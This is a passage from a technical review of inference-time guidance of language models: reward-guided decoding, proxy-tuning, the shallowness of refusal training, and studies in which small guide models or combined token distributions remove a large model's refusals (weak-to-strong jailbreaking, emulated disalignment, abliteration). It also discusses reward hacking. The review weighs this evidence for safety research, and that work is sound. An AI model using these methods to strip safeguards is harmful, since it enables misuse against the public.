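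Scores based only on the text so far can still favour an answer that starts well and leads nowhere. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, therefore add a lookahead step. When the draw produces duplicates of a low-scoring answer, the software tries rewriting the last block of each duplicate. It generates a couple of trial continuations from the old and new versions, and uses their scores to decide whether to switch. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent correct, next to those for the same model after reinforcement learning on maths:

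| Test | No guidance | Sequential Monte Carlo | With lookahead | Trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 49.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Programming problems | 32.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.8 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |

The programming result needs some caution because the reward came mainly from running the code against unit tests. The benchmark grades answers the same way, and few real requests come with such a reliable check. In the science test, where a reward model with 1.5 billion weights did the scoring, the gain was much smaller. On a subset of 82 programming problems, more computation raised the score to 94%, but this took about 144,000 tokens per problem. Without lookahead, the score stopped improving at 73%.

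### Scoring every next token at once

Generating spare answers becomes expensive when the model is large. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid it by changing what the reward model outputs. Their autoregressive reward model has the same architecture as a language model, so a single pass gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The reward of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' scores:

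$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses the usual pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and adjusts the small model until the preferred answer has the higher total. In one example, about how to deal with people who disagree with you, the trained model gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". To write each token, the software combines the small model's scores with the large model's probabilities:

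$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\cdot\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

These rewards have to be logarithms of probabilities, but Xu and colleagues prove that this form can express any set of preferences over whole answers that an ordinary reward model can. This is because adding the same number to every answer's reward doesn't change the preferences. In the two-answer example, subtracting 1.31 from the rewards of 0 and 1 turns them into the logarithms of 27% and 73%, and the gap between them is still 1. Rescaling at every token instead of over whole answers still introduces an error, which also affects proxy-tuning.

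The first test used a 7-billion-weight Llama model with guides of the same size. It compared this guidance with direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a language model's own weights on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged replies to 300 prompts.

| Method | How it scores the next step | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
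| ARGS | Ordinary reward model reads the unfinished answer | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | Continues the answer from ten candidate tokens and scores the results | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | Writes and scores short segments until one is good enough | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | Small model scores every next token in one pass | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

Xu and colleagues mainly tested whether a small reward model could guide much larger models. They used one 7-billion-weight reward model to guide the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Tülu 2, which had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. They compared each guided model with a version of the same size that had gone through DPO. An automatic judge compared the guided and DPO models' answers to 805 prompts with those of the unguided 7-billion-weight model.

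The guided model beat its DPO counterpart at 7 billion weights and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, guidance recovered more than 70% of the gap between the untrained and the DPO version, although it required training no model larger than 7 billion weights. When the judge compared the answers with GPT-4's instead, guidance recovered over 60% of the gap after adjusting for answer length and 50% without the adjustment.

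Best-of-16 sampling with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model did worse than GenARM in direct comparisons at every model size, and it needed 16 times as much computation from the large model. In length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4, however, it did better than GenARM and even the 70-billion-parameter DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its answers being much shorter than GPT-4's, which the adjustment favours.

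Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM's training compares only total scores for whole answers, so words such as "and" or "the" can score highly just for appearing in preferred ones. They prompt the large model first to be helpful and then to be unhelpful, and measure how much each token's probability changes. Only tokens with a large change get a reward, positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones. With a 7-billion-parameter guide trained on these rewards, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 had a length-adjusted win rate of 82.5% against the unguided 7-billion model, compared with 82.0% for the 70-billion DPO model. The difference is small, but the result suggests that a better training signal can close most of the gap that GenARM left.

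Different users may want different things from the same model. GenARM handles this by using one reward model per preference and adding their scores with adjustable weights. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single reward model on all the preferences and gives it the desired weights as an input. A guide with 1.1 billion parameters steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards different mixes of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Hypervolume, a standard measure of the range and quality of the available trade-offs, rose from 44.4 with GenARM to 82.1 with PARM. The improvement was much smaller, from 114.8 to 121.7, in a test with a 7-billion-parameter guide, a 65-billion-parameter model and only two preferences.

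Replacing three reward models with one cut the time to generate 512 tokens from 48.4 to 39.0 seconds. The saving is only about a fifth because the 7-billion-parameter model still has to run for every token. For the same reason, small guides add relatively little computation when the main model is very large. They can even speed up generation if the small model drafts several tokens at a time and the software checks them with the full combination of models. Mitchell and colleagues made emulated fine-tuning nearly 2.5 times faster this way, without changing the text it produced. Reward guidance also works on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) made guidance of these models up to 4.4 times faster by reusing each reward calculation for several tokens.

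### A tuned model and its base as a reward model

The formula for the tilted distribution can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. This is why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues substitute the log-ratio for the reward in the formula for preferences between two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels, and only the language model's own probabilities are left to train. Emulated fine-tuning uses the same rearrangement to get its implicit reward from a pair of small models.

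An implicit reward already comes divided into tokens, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a small tuned model $\pi_+$ and its untuned version $\pi_-$ supply the reward, with $\beta_S$ as the price of drifting in the small model's training. Tilting a large model $\pi_L$ by that reward, at a price of $\beta$, gives

$$\pi_L(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_+(y \mid x)}{\pi_-(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta_S/\beta}$$

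Applied one token at a time, this is the proxy-tuning rule, with $\alpha = \beta_S/\beta$. Doubling the strength of the small pair therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the large model. A small pair and a small reward model supply the same kind of adjustment. GenARM runs only one small model instead of two, while a small pair needs no special training if someone has already published both versions.

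*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) points out that an implicit reward depends on how well the underlying language model predicts text, and that it can be less reliable on text that differs from the training data.

### How guidance goes wrong

All these methods can exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. More computation can then raise the score while making the answers worse. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is bad but gets the top score by mistake. Best-of-10 selects such an answer about 10% of the time, and best-of-100 about 63%.

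*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods including best-of-N, true quality first rises and then falls as selection by a flawed reward gets stricter. It proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in accuracy on arithmetic word problems. With a correction that made selection more pessimistic about high scores, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports less reward hacking from a method that intervenes only where the language model is very uncertain about what comes next.

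Strong guidance can also make text less fluent, because the original model's probabilities keep an answer grammatical and coherent. When Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on Tülu 2 at its usual strength, the model wrote gibberish, and they had to cut the strength to about a quarter of that. They suspect that ARGS's reward model, which was trained only on finished answers, becomes less accurate as unfinished answers get longer. Shen and colleagues also found that GenARM's answers were less varied than those from their own method, although DPO's were the least varied.

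A small guide may also rate its own kind of answer above a better one. Suppose a large model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a wrong one 10%, while the guide gives the right token 40% and the wrong one 60%. Multiplying the probabilities leaves the right token at 86%. If the software first raises the guide's probabilities to the tenth power, the right token falls to 14%. Shen and colleagues prove that as this exponent grows without limit, the guided model always picks the token the guide rates most likely, so it can do no better than the guide's own choices. Their method multiplies the two models' probabilities in the same way, so it has the same limitation, even if its guide makes fewer mistakes.

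At moderate strength, the large model's own probabilities can still outweigh a weak preference from the guide, which is how a guide with 7 billion weights could improve a model with 70 billion. Choosing among finished answers reduces the risk further, since the large model writes every candidate and the small one only has to recognise the best. That may be why a reward model with 0.6 billion weights did about as well as one with 8 billion in Wang and colleagues' maths tests.

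## Why refusal is easy to shift and knowledge is not

A guide model can change how a more knowledgeable model behaves if the change is simple enough for a small model to learn, and refusal seems to be. In the most closely studied models, refusal training changed a few tokens a lot and most tokens very little, and much of what the models had learned in pretraining remained. The evidence is weaker for models that reason before they answer.

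### Where tuning changes a reply

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to answer 1,000 requests, taking its most probable token at each position. They then gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". In a reply about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were also the base model's top choices. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

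The gap also narrowed as the replies went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked in the base model's top five on average. This measure understates the effect of tuning, because the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, and a reply that begins "Thank you for asking! The" almost has to continue with an answer. But it shows that the base model could supply the rest of a reply once the chat model had started it. When Lin and colleagues put general instructions and three fixed example answers in the prompt, untuned models matched or beat some tuned ones on the researchers' own test.

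Qi and colleagues studied harmful requests by feeding harmful answers to tuned and base models one token at a time and measuring the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. The tuned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. As with Llama, starting the base Gemma model's replies with a short refusal phrase made them mostly harmless, with a harmfulness rate of 1.0% to 14.1%. Conversely, when a reply already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%.

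Such shallow training can be enough for a model to pass a test. Suppose a publisher trains an assistant not to give away the endings of novels. Before this training, the model starts to answer 90% of requests for an ending and gives the ending in 80% of the answers it starts, so it reveals 72% of endings. Training cuts the chance of starting to 1% and changes nothing else. The assistant now reveals only 0.8% of endings, but when it does start to answer, the chance of a spoiler is still 80%.

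Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so if these nearly always open with a refusal, the model is rarely trained on the later part of a harmful reply.

Refusal is also easy to shift for a mathematical reason. In ordinary next-token training, the push on the correct token's logit equals one minus that token's probability. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 10%, the push is 0.9. Once the reply reads "I cannot", pretraining alone may give the next word a probability of 98%, so the push is only 0.02. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a general version of this argument, in which nearly all the learning happens at the tokens that start the refusal.

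"Shallow" training still has some effect later in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard preference training made unsafe tokens less likely 20 to 100 tokens into a reply, though only about a third as strongly as a method designed to go deeper. A model's internal states can also contain more information about harm than its replies suggest. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that those states distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer got longer, at least when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and read the states there.

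### One direction or several?

A language model represents each token between its layers as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a property of the text, such as its sentiment, corresponds to a direction in this space, so that the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

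In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction like this in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found one in every model. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

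The models' other abilities barely depended on this direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each of five families with and without it. Scores on general knowledge, school science and arithmetic changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores on a test of misleading questions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models, perhaps because the test covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. They warn that the direction might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal, and that larger or newer models may differ.

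Later work found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched three model families for other directions that control refusal and found several in the same model. Some worked independently, so changing one left the others intact. The researchers also found whole regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction affected refusal.

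In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Each had its own direction. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. When the researchers suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

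Detecting harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which an attack stopped a model from refusing a request, but the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the directions for harm and refusal in gpt-oss.

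These experiments don't show directly that guidance can shift refusal, because they changed models' internal states, whereas a guide model changes only the final scores. But their results are consistent with the token probabilities. Several internal features may contribute to refusal, but in most of these models they affect one simple outcome and have little to do with how well the model does arithmetic or recalls facts.

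### What refusal training leaves behind

If refusal training erased the information a model declines to give, shifting the refusal would achieve little. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) tested whether the information remains in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They used three small chat models, two from the Gemma 2 family and one Yi model. Their questions had numerical answers and were of a kind such models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

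They first got the models to answer despite their refusal training and recorded the numbers they gave. Then they gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country or occupation, and saved its activations. Finally, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the recorded number. Because the neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or drugs, the probe can succeed only if the name alone activates related information in the model.

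For the largest model, with 9 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and recorded numbers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Results were best on average for countries and much weaker for political figures and invented personal names.

A second experiment bears more directly on refusal training. Base models don't refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could fit probes to a base model's activations and its ordinary answers. They then applied the probes to that model's tuned version. On many questions, especially about countries, these probes predicted the tuned model's numbers about as well as probes fitted to the tuned model itself. Tuning had therefore left some of the information represented in much the same way. The probes' predictions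 also correlated with the 9-billion-weight model's rankings of occupations in pairwise comparisons, at above 0.7 for two of the attributes.

Some of this information is "knowledge" only in a loose sense. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and the numbers may only be stereotypes picked up from the training text. The study measured whether the information survived without checking whether it was true. Each correlation also comes from whichever layer gave the best result, which overstates how well the probes work. Because every answer was a single number, the study provides little evidence about whether a model keeps the many connected facts and steps needed for a difficult technical task. Arditi and colleagues' tests provide better evidence on that point, since general ability hardly changed in them.

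### Willingness and ability

Willingness is whether a model attempts an answer, and ability is how good the answer is when it does. The example of the assistant that refuses to reveal how novels end shows why a small guide can affect willingness much more easily than ability.

Training cut the assistant's chance of starting an answer from 90% to 1%. The odds fell from 9 to 1 in favour to 99 to 1 against, a factor of 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is about 6.8, so training lowered the logit for starting an answer by about 6.8 relative to the alternative. A pair of small models trained on the same rule could have supplied that shift through proxy-tuning. They wouldn't have needed training on any novels, because they would only have to learn to recognise a request for an ending, which is much easier than learning how thousands of books end. Adding 6.8 back to the logit would return the chance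 of starting an answer to 90%.

Suppose someone asks about a detective novel that was not in the large model's training data. The book has ten suspects, ten possible weapons and ten rooms, and the large model gives each option an equal chance. If the guide wasn't trained on the book either, it has no information that favours the right option, so guidance leaves the chance of naming the right suspect at 10%, and the chance of getting all three details right at 0.1%. Stronger guidance doesn't help, because it only multiplies differences already present in the guide. The guided model will give a fluent answer that is almost certainly wrong.

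If the guide does know the book, it can raise the probability of the right suspect. But then the knowledge comes from the guide, so the reader could have asked it directly. In the programming tests described earlier, a large model steered by a specialised code model scored little or no better than the code model alone. Expertise also takes far more training and capacity than a rule about when to decline.

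A training experiment shows a similar contrast. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had reasoning models of various sizes write out reasoning about safety rules and trained other models to imitate it. Smaller teachers sometimes made students safer but did more damage to the students' general ability. A student with 14 billion weights lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests when its teacher had 1.5 billion. This method changes the student's weights, so the loss may not carry over to guidance, but it shows that a small model can pass on its limitations along with its caution.

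In practice, willingness and ability are hard to separate because a model can have an ability that it doesn't normally show. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did far better on multiple-choice questions when a pair of small models steered it to work through them. So a low score from an unguided model doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. But a guide can't draw out something that neither model has learned, which is why some developers remove dangerous material from the training data instead of relying on refusals.

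An attack success rate mostly measures willingness, since it ignores the quality of the answers.

### Does reasoning make refusal deeper?

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, so the decision to refuse could form at many more points. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety policies in their chain of thought, a method called deliberative alignment.

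In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so the reasoning influenced the decision. With gpt-oss-20b, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

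They then looked for where in the chain the decision formed, using 32 requests per model for which different chains led to different outcomes. In an 8-billion-weight model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead consistently to refusal and the other consistently to compliance. In gpt-oss-20b the decision formed more gradually. The single-direction account also fitted reasoning models less well. Suppressing the direction reduced refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems more entangled with their other abilities.

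Reasoning about harm doesn't guarantee a refusal, though. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed about as high as in well-aligned models for most of the chain of thought, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. The well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching these heads off brought the attack success rate below 10%. So even in a reasoning model, a small part of the network can determine whether the model refuses.

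Comparisons across models give mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes them safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models, and the three safest were all reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, a Qwen3-Next model and gpt-oss-120b. But Gemma 3 27B, which does not reason before answering, was in the top five, and models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were consistently less safe than the models they were built from. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the same or closely related models with and without reasoning. Both versions refused almost all plainly harmful requests, but the reasoning versions usually refused fewer disguised ones.

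The kind of training seems to matter more than the reasoning itself. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two Phi-4 models trained for general reasoning did significantly worse on safety tests than models trained specifically to reason about safety. But Yin and colleagues counted a Phi model among their well-aligned examples, so these rankings also depend on the test.

Training aimed at safety reasoning can change where a model differs from its base version. *SAVeR²* reports that KL divergence stays high through both the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but stays low on general data. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence between the safety-trained model and a version without that training was spread over the assessment of the request, peaked around the decision and then faded. The effect goes deeper than a stock phrase at the start of a reply, but it is still concentrated around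 one decision.

Some of the base model's behaviour can also survive this kind of training. When Pathmanathan and Huang's student models gave unsafe answers, their token probabilities tended to be closer to the original model's than when they gave safe ones. Many of the failures were due to chance, since for a significant share of the requests that a student had answered unsafely, more than half of eight further attempts were safe.

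The case for deep refusal therefore depends heavily on a few well-trained models, above all gpt-oss. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the two models whose decisions they traced differ in size as well as training, so they can't tell which explains the contrast. There is little evidence of this kind on the largest reasoning models. These studies also tested prompts, reasoning text and internal states rather than small guide models. A guide would influence the chain of thought as well as the answer, because the large model continues from text that includes every token the guide changes. This could make a reasoning model's refusals either easier or harder to shift.

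## What tests on safety-trained models found

Guidance from small models has overcome refusal training almost completely in some older large models. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the share that the model answered rose from 0.2% to 99.2%. On a second set of 100 questions, it rose from zero to 100%.

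This result shows that Llama 2's refusals were not durable, but it is much weaker evidence about how much danger guidance adds. Any reply without a refusal counted as a success, and the small guide model answered 96.5% of the AdvBench requests by itself.

### Compliance with and without guidance

Zhao and colleagues tested five models on AdvBench, with these attack success rates in percent:

| Model | Without guidance | With guidance | Increase in points |
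|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 1.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Baichuan2, 13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna, 13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 15.0 |
| InternLM, 20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 |

Three of the five models already answered most of the requests without guidance, so guidance had few refusals to remove. The evidence that guidance can defeat strong refusal training comes almost entirely from Llama 2.

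Llama 2's refusals were also much less reliable outside English. When the researchers translated 200 questions, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 38.0% of the French versions and 78.5% of the Chinese versions without guidance. Guidance raised both figures to about 95%.

The result also depended on the guide. A guide with only 1.3 billion weights brought the 70-billion-weight model's rate to 74.0%, and the least effective guide brought it to 35.7%.

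Token distributions can also be turned against refusal training without a small guide model. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that combining the distributions of a base model and its safety-trained version can produce more harmful text than either model does alone. The difference between the two versions acts as an implicit reward for safe replies, which an attacker can use for the opposite purpose. Zhou and colleagues argue that stronger safety training can therefore create more potential for harm, and they support this with experiments on synthetic data.

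The paper's main tests used four pairs of models with 7 billion weights each. They compared its method with three others on harmless and harmful requests from three datasets, and two automated judges scored the replies. The paper's method had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of the 48 comparisons. For Llama 2, its average rate was 37.0%, compared with 21.3% for the base model when prompted to misbehave and 2.1% for the chat model under the same conditions.

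These rates are much lower than Zhao and colleagues' partly because the judges looked for harmful content rather than the absence of a refusal, and because half the comparisons used harmless requests. On one dataset, about 23% of the replies to harmless requests were harmful, compared with 5–8% for the base model. A model that answers harmless requests with harmful text is a safety problem, but it isn't necessarily more useful to someone with a particular goal. The models in each pair were also the same size, so these results don't show what a small model can do to a large one.

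### What counts as a successful attack

Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of common refusals, so even a vague or irrelevant reply would pass. To check this measure, they had crowd workers rate the guided 13-billion-parameter model's replies to 100 questions, and the workers' judgements of whether the attack had succeeded matched the automatic ones in every case. This makes it unlikely that many of the successes were refusals the list had missed. However, the workers rated how harmful the replies seemed, and nobody with relevant expertise checked whether the advice would work.

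Attacks with similar success rates can produce replies that differ greatly in harmfulness. On the 100-question set, an earlier attack on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 99.0% of the time, almost as often as guidance, but its replies had an average harm score of 2.56, compared with 4.30 for guidance.

The harm score is also an imperfect measure because it comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, with the sign reversed so that the replies people would like least get the highest scores. Harmful replies should score highly, but rambling or useless ones might too. On the replies that crowd workers rated, the harm score had a correlation of 0.43 with their ratings, compared with 0.47 for a second automated score, in which GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 5. Each automated score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings, though Zhao and colleagues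 call the correlations strong. Two people rated each reply, and the researchers kept the higher rating, which makes the replies look somewhat more harmful than an average would.

GPT-4 was instructed to give a 5 to a reply that fully carried out a request forbidden by Meta's usage policy. The score measures how completely a model breaks the rules, so a reply can score high without being much help. In the paper's tax fraud example, the guided 70-billion-parameter model got a 5 and the small guide got a 4. The large model's reply explains that people commit tax fraud by filing false returns or by not filing at all, and warns that offenders may face prosecution. It is more detailed than the small model's reply, but it would teach someone planning tax fraud almost nothing.

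Judges can also disagree widely about the same text. On harmful requests from one of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, one judge marked 35.5% of the Llama 2 replies as harmful and the other marked 60.2% of the same replies. A change in the attack could also produce a difference that large.

The requests are another limitation. AdvBench consists of short, explicit instructions that cover profanity, threats and misinformation as well as serious crimes. Writing an insult takes no special knowledge, so a small model can do it about as well as a large one. A technically difficult crime would take many steps, and the person attempting it would need the model to notice mistakes, adapt to circumstances and stay accurate throughout. One reply to a one-sentence request is little evidence of whether a model could do that.

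### How much the large model added

An attacker who can already run a compliant small model has no reason to steer a large one unless the large model's answers are better. So the important comparison for misuse is between the guided large model and the small guide alone. On AdvBench, the guided large model's compliance rate is 99 points higher than the unguided large model's, but only 2.7 points higher than the small guide's.

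Harm scores give some idea of whether the answers improved. These are the averages for Llama 2 on the two sets already described and on two broader ones, SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench:

| Test | 7B guide alone | 13B with guidance | 70B with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.36 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| 100 questions | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.30 |
| SALAD-Bench | 2.29 | 3.11 | 3.32 |
| SORRY-Bench | 2.37 | 2.82 | 2.97 |

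The guided models scored higher than the small guide on every test, and GPT-4 also rated them higher. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave the guide 3.47 and the guided 70-billion-parameter model 4.07. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack draws on the large model's knowledge.

That is plausible, but the results for the two large models make it less convincing. The 70-billion-weight model is more than five times as large as the 13-billion one and should know considerably more, yet its harm scores are only 0.01 to 0.21 higher. On SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench, the reported margins of error for the two models overlap. The 13-billion model already showed most of the improvement over the small guide. Perhaps the requests were too easy for the extra knowledge to matter, or perhaps the harm score doesn't measure it. GPT-4's ratings of the two models differ a little more, at 3.84 and 4.07 on AdvBench.

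Harm scores rose as the researchers increased the guide's influence. Part of a guided model's higher score may therefore come from guidance exaggerating the difference between the two small models, rather than from the large model.

Results from the other model families are also mixed. On the 100 questions, the small InternLM model alone had a harm score of 4.93, slightly higher than the guided 20-billion-parameter model's 4.86. But GPT-4 rated the guided model's replies as more harmful, as Zhao and colleagues expected, giving them 4.83 compared with 4.31 for the small model's.

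Zhao and colleagues also compared the guided 70-billion-parameter model's replies on AdvBench with the small guide's. The wording overlapped little, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical wording, but similarity in meaning scored 0.79. The large model therefore often said much the same thing as the guide without copying it word for word.

The benign proxy-tuning tests are better evidence that a large model can contribute knowledge, because their questions had correct answers. The guided model usually beat its guide, though only slightly in some subjects. The same could happen with harmful requests. The large model would add more where it knew more than the guide and the guide's influence left that knowledge intact. A good test would have specialists blindly grade the guide's and the guided model's answers to difficult tasks, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments did not include one.

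### Newer models and reasoning models

Developers have changed how they train refusals since Llama 2 came out in 2023. Zhao and colleagues also ran a short test on the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 2024. Guidance produced an attack success rate above 95% on the 100 questions, with a harm score of 3.74. The weakness therefore lasted for at least one more generation of Llama models, which also answered without reasoning first.

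Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, extended the tests to Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. They report higher attack success rates than earlier methods, with the clearest improvement on gpt-oss-120b. Although gpt-oss is the main example of a model whose refusals seem to depend on more than the opening words of a response, its safety training evidently doesn't rule out attacks of this kind.

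But a method can beat earlier ones without coming close to 99%, so this ranking doesn't justify applying the Llama 2 figure to gpt-oss. One reasoning model also doesn't represent all of them, since they differ so much in how they arrive at a refusal.

Lu and colleagues also measured the "jailbreak tax", the ability a model loses when an attack overcomes its refusals. The loss was close to zero on two sets of maths problems. This fits the evidence that refusal and ability are largely separate, and suggests that guidance need not reduce a large model's ability to its guide's level. Maths problems have the advantage of definite answers, but scores on them don't show how accurate a model is about the subjects it was trained to refuse.

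Lu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions about the small models, guidance brings the large model's predictions closer, on average, to those it would have made before safety training. They show that this guarantee weakens gradually as the assumptions fail. At best, then, the method recovers what the model could already do, which may be a great deal in a capable model.

No published study seems to have tested small-model guidance against the refusals of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Zhang et al. and others have shown that guidance can improve reasoning in newer models, but their experiments did not involve refusals. We don't know how often guidance would succeed against a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

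More is known about other attacks on 2026 models. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build working cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it at Anthropic and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. An attacker would have little need for a guide model against a model like that.

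### Guidance compared with changing the weights

The other main way to remove refusals from an open-weight model is to change its weights, either by further training or by editing them directly, which is often called abliteration. The result is an ordinary model file that no longer refuses most requests.

Zhao and colleagues argued that guidance is a serious threat partly because it avoids the substantial computation needed to retrain a 70-billion-weight model. Two guides with 7 billion weights each together add only about 20% to the computation for each token, and two with 1.3 billion weights each add under 4%. But guidance requires this extra computation for every token, whereas retraining is done once.

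Changing the weights has also become easier. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's findings, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is small compared with the cost of the hardware needed to run a very large model, so guidance would save little for anyone able to run one. Most people who want a modified model don't have to pay even that, because they can use one that somebody else has already made.

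A changed model also keeps its new behaviour when it is run in standard software, and anyone who downloads it gets the same behaviour. Guidance, however, works only while software runs all the models together and combines their predictions. The large model's refusals return when the guides are switched off. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attack without training is simple to distribute, since it can reuse models that are already public. The recipient still has to set up and run several models together instead of opening a single file.

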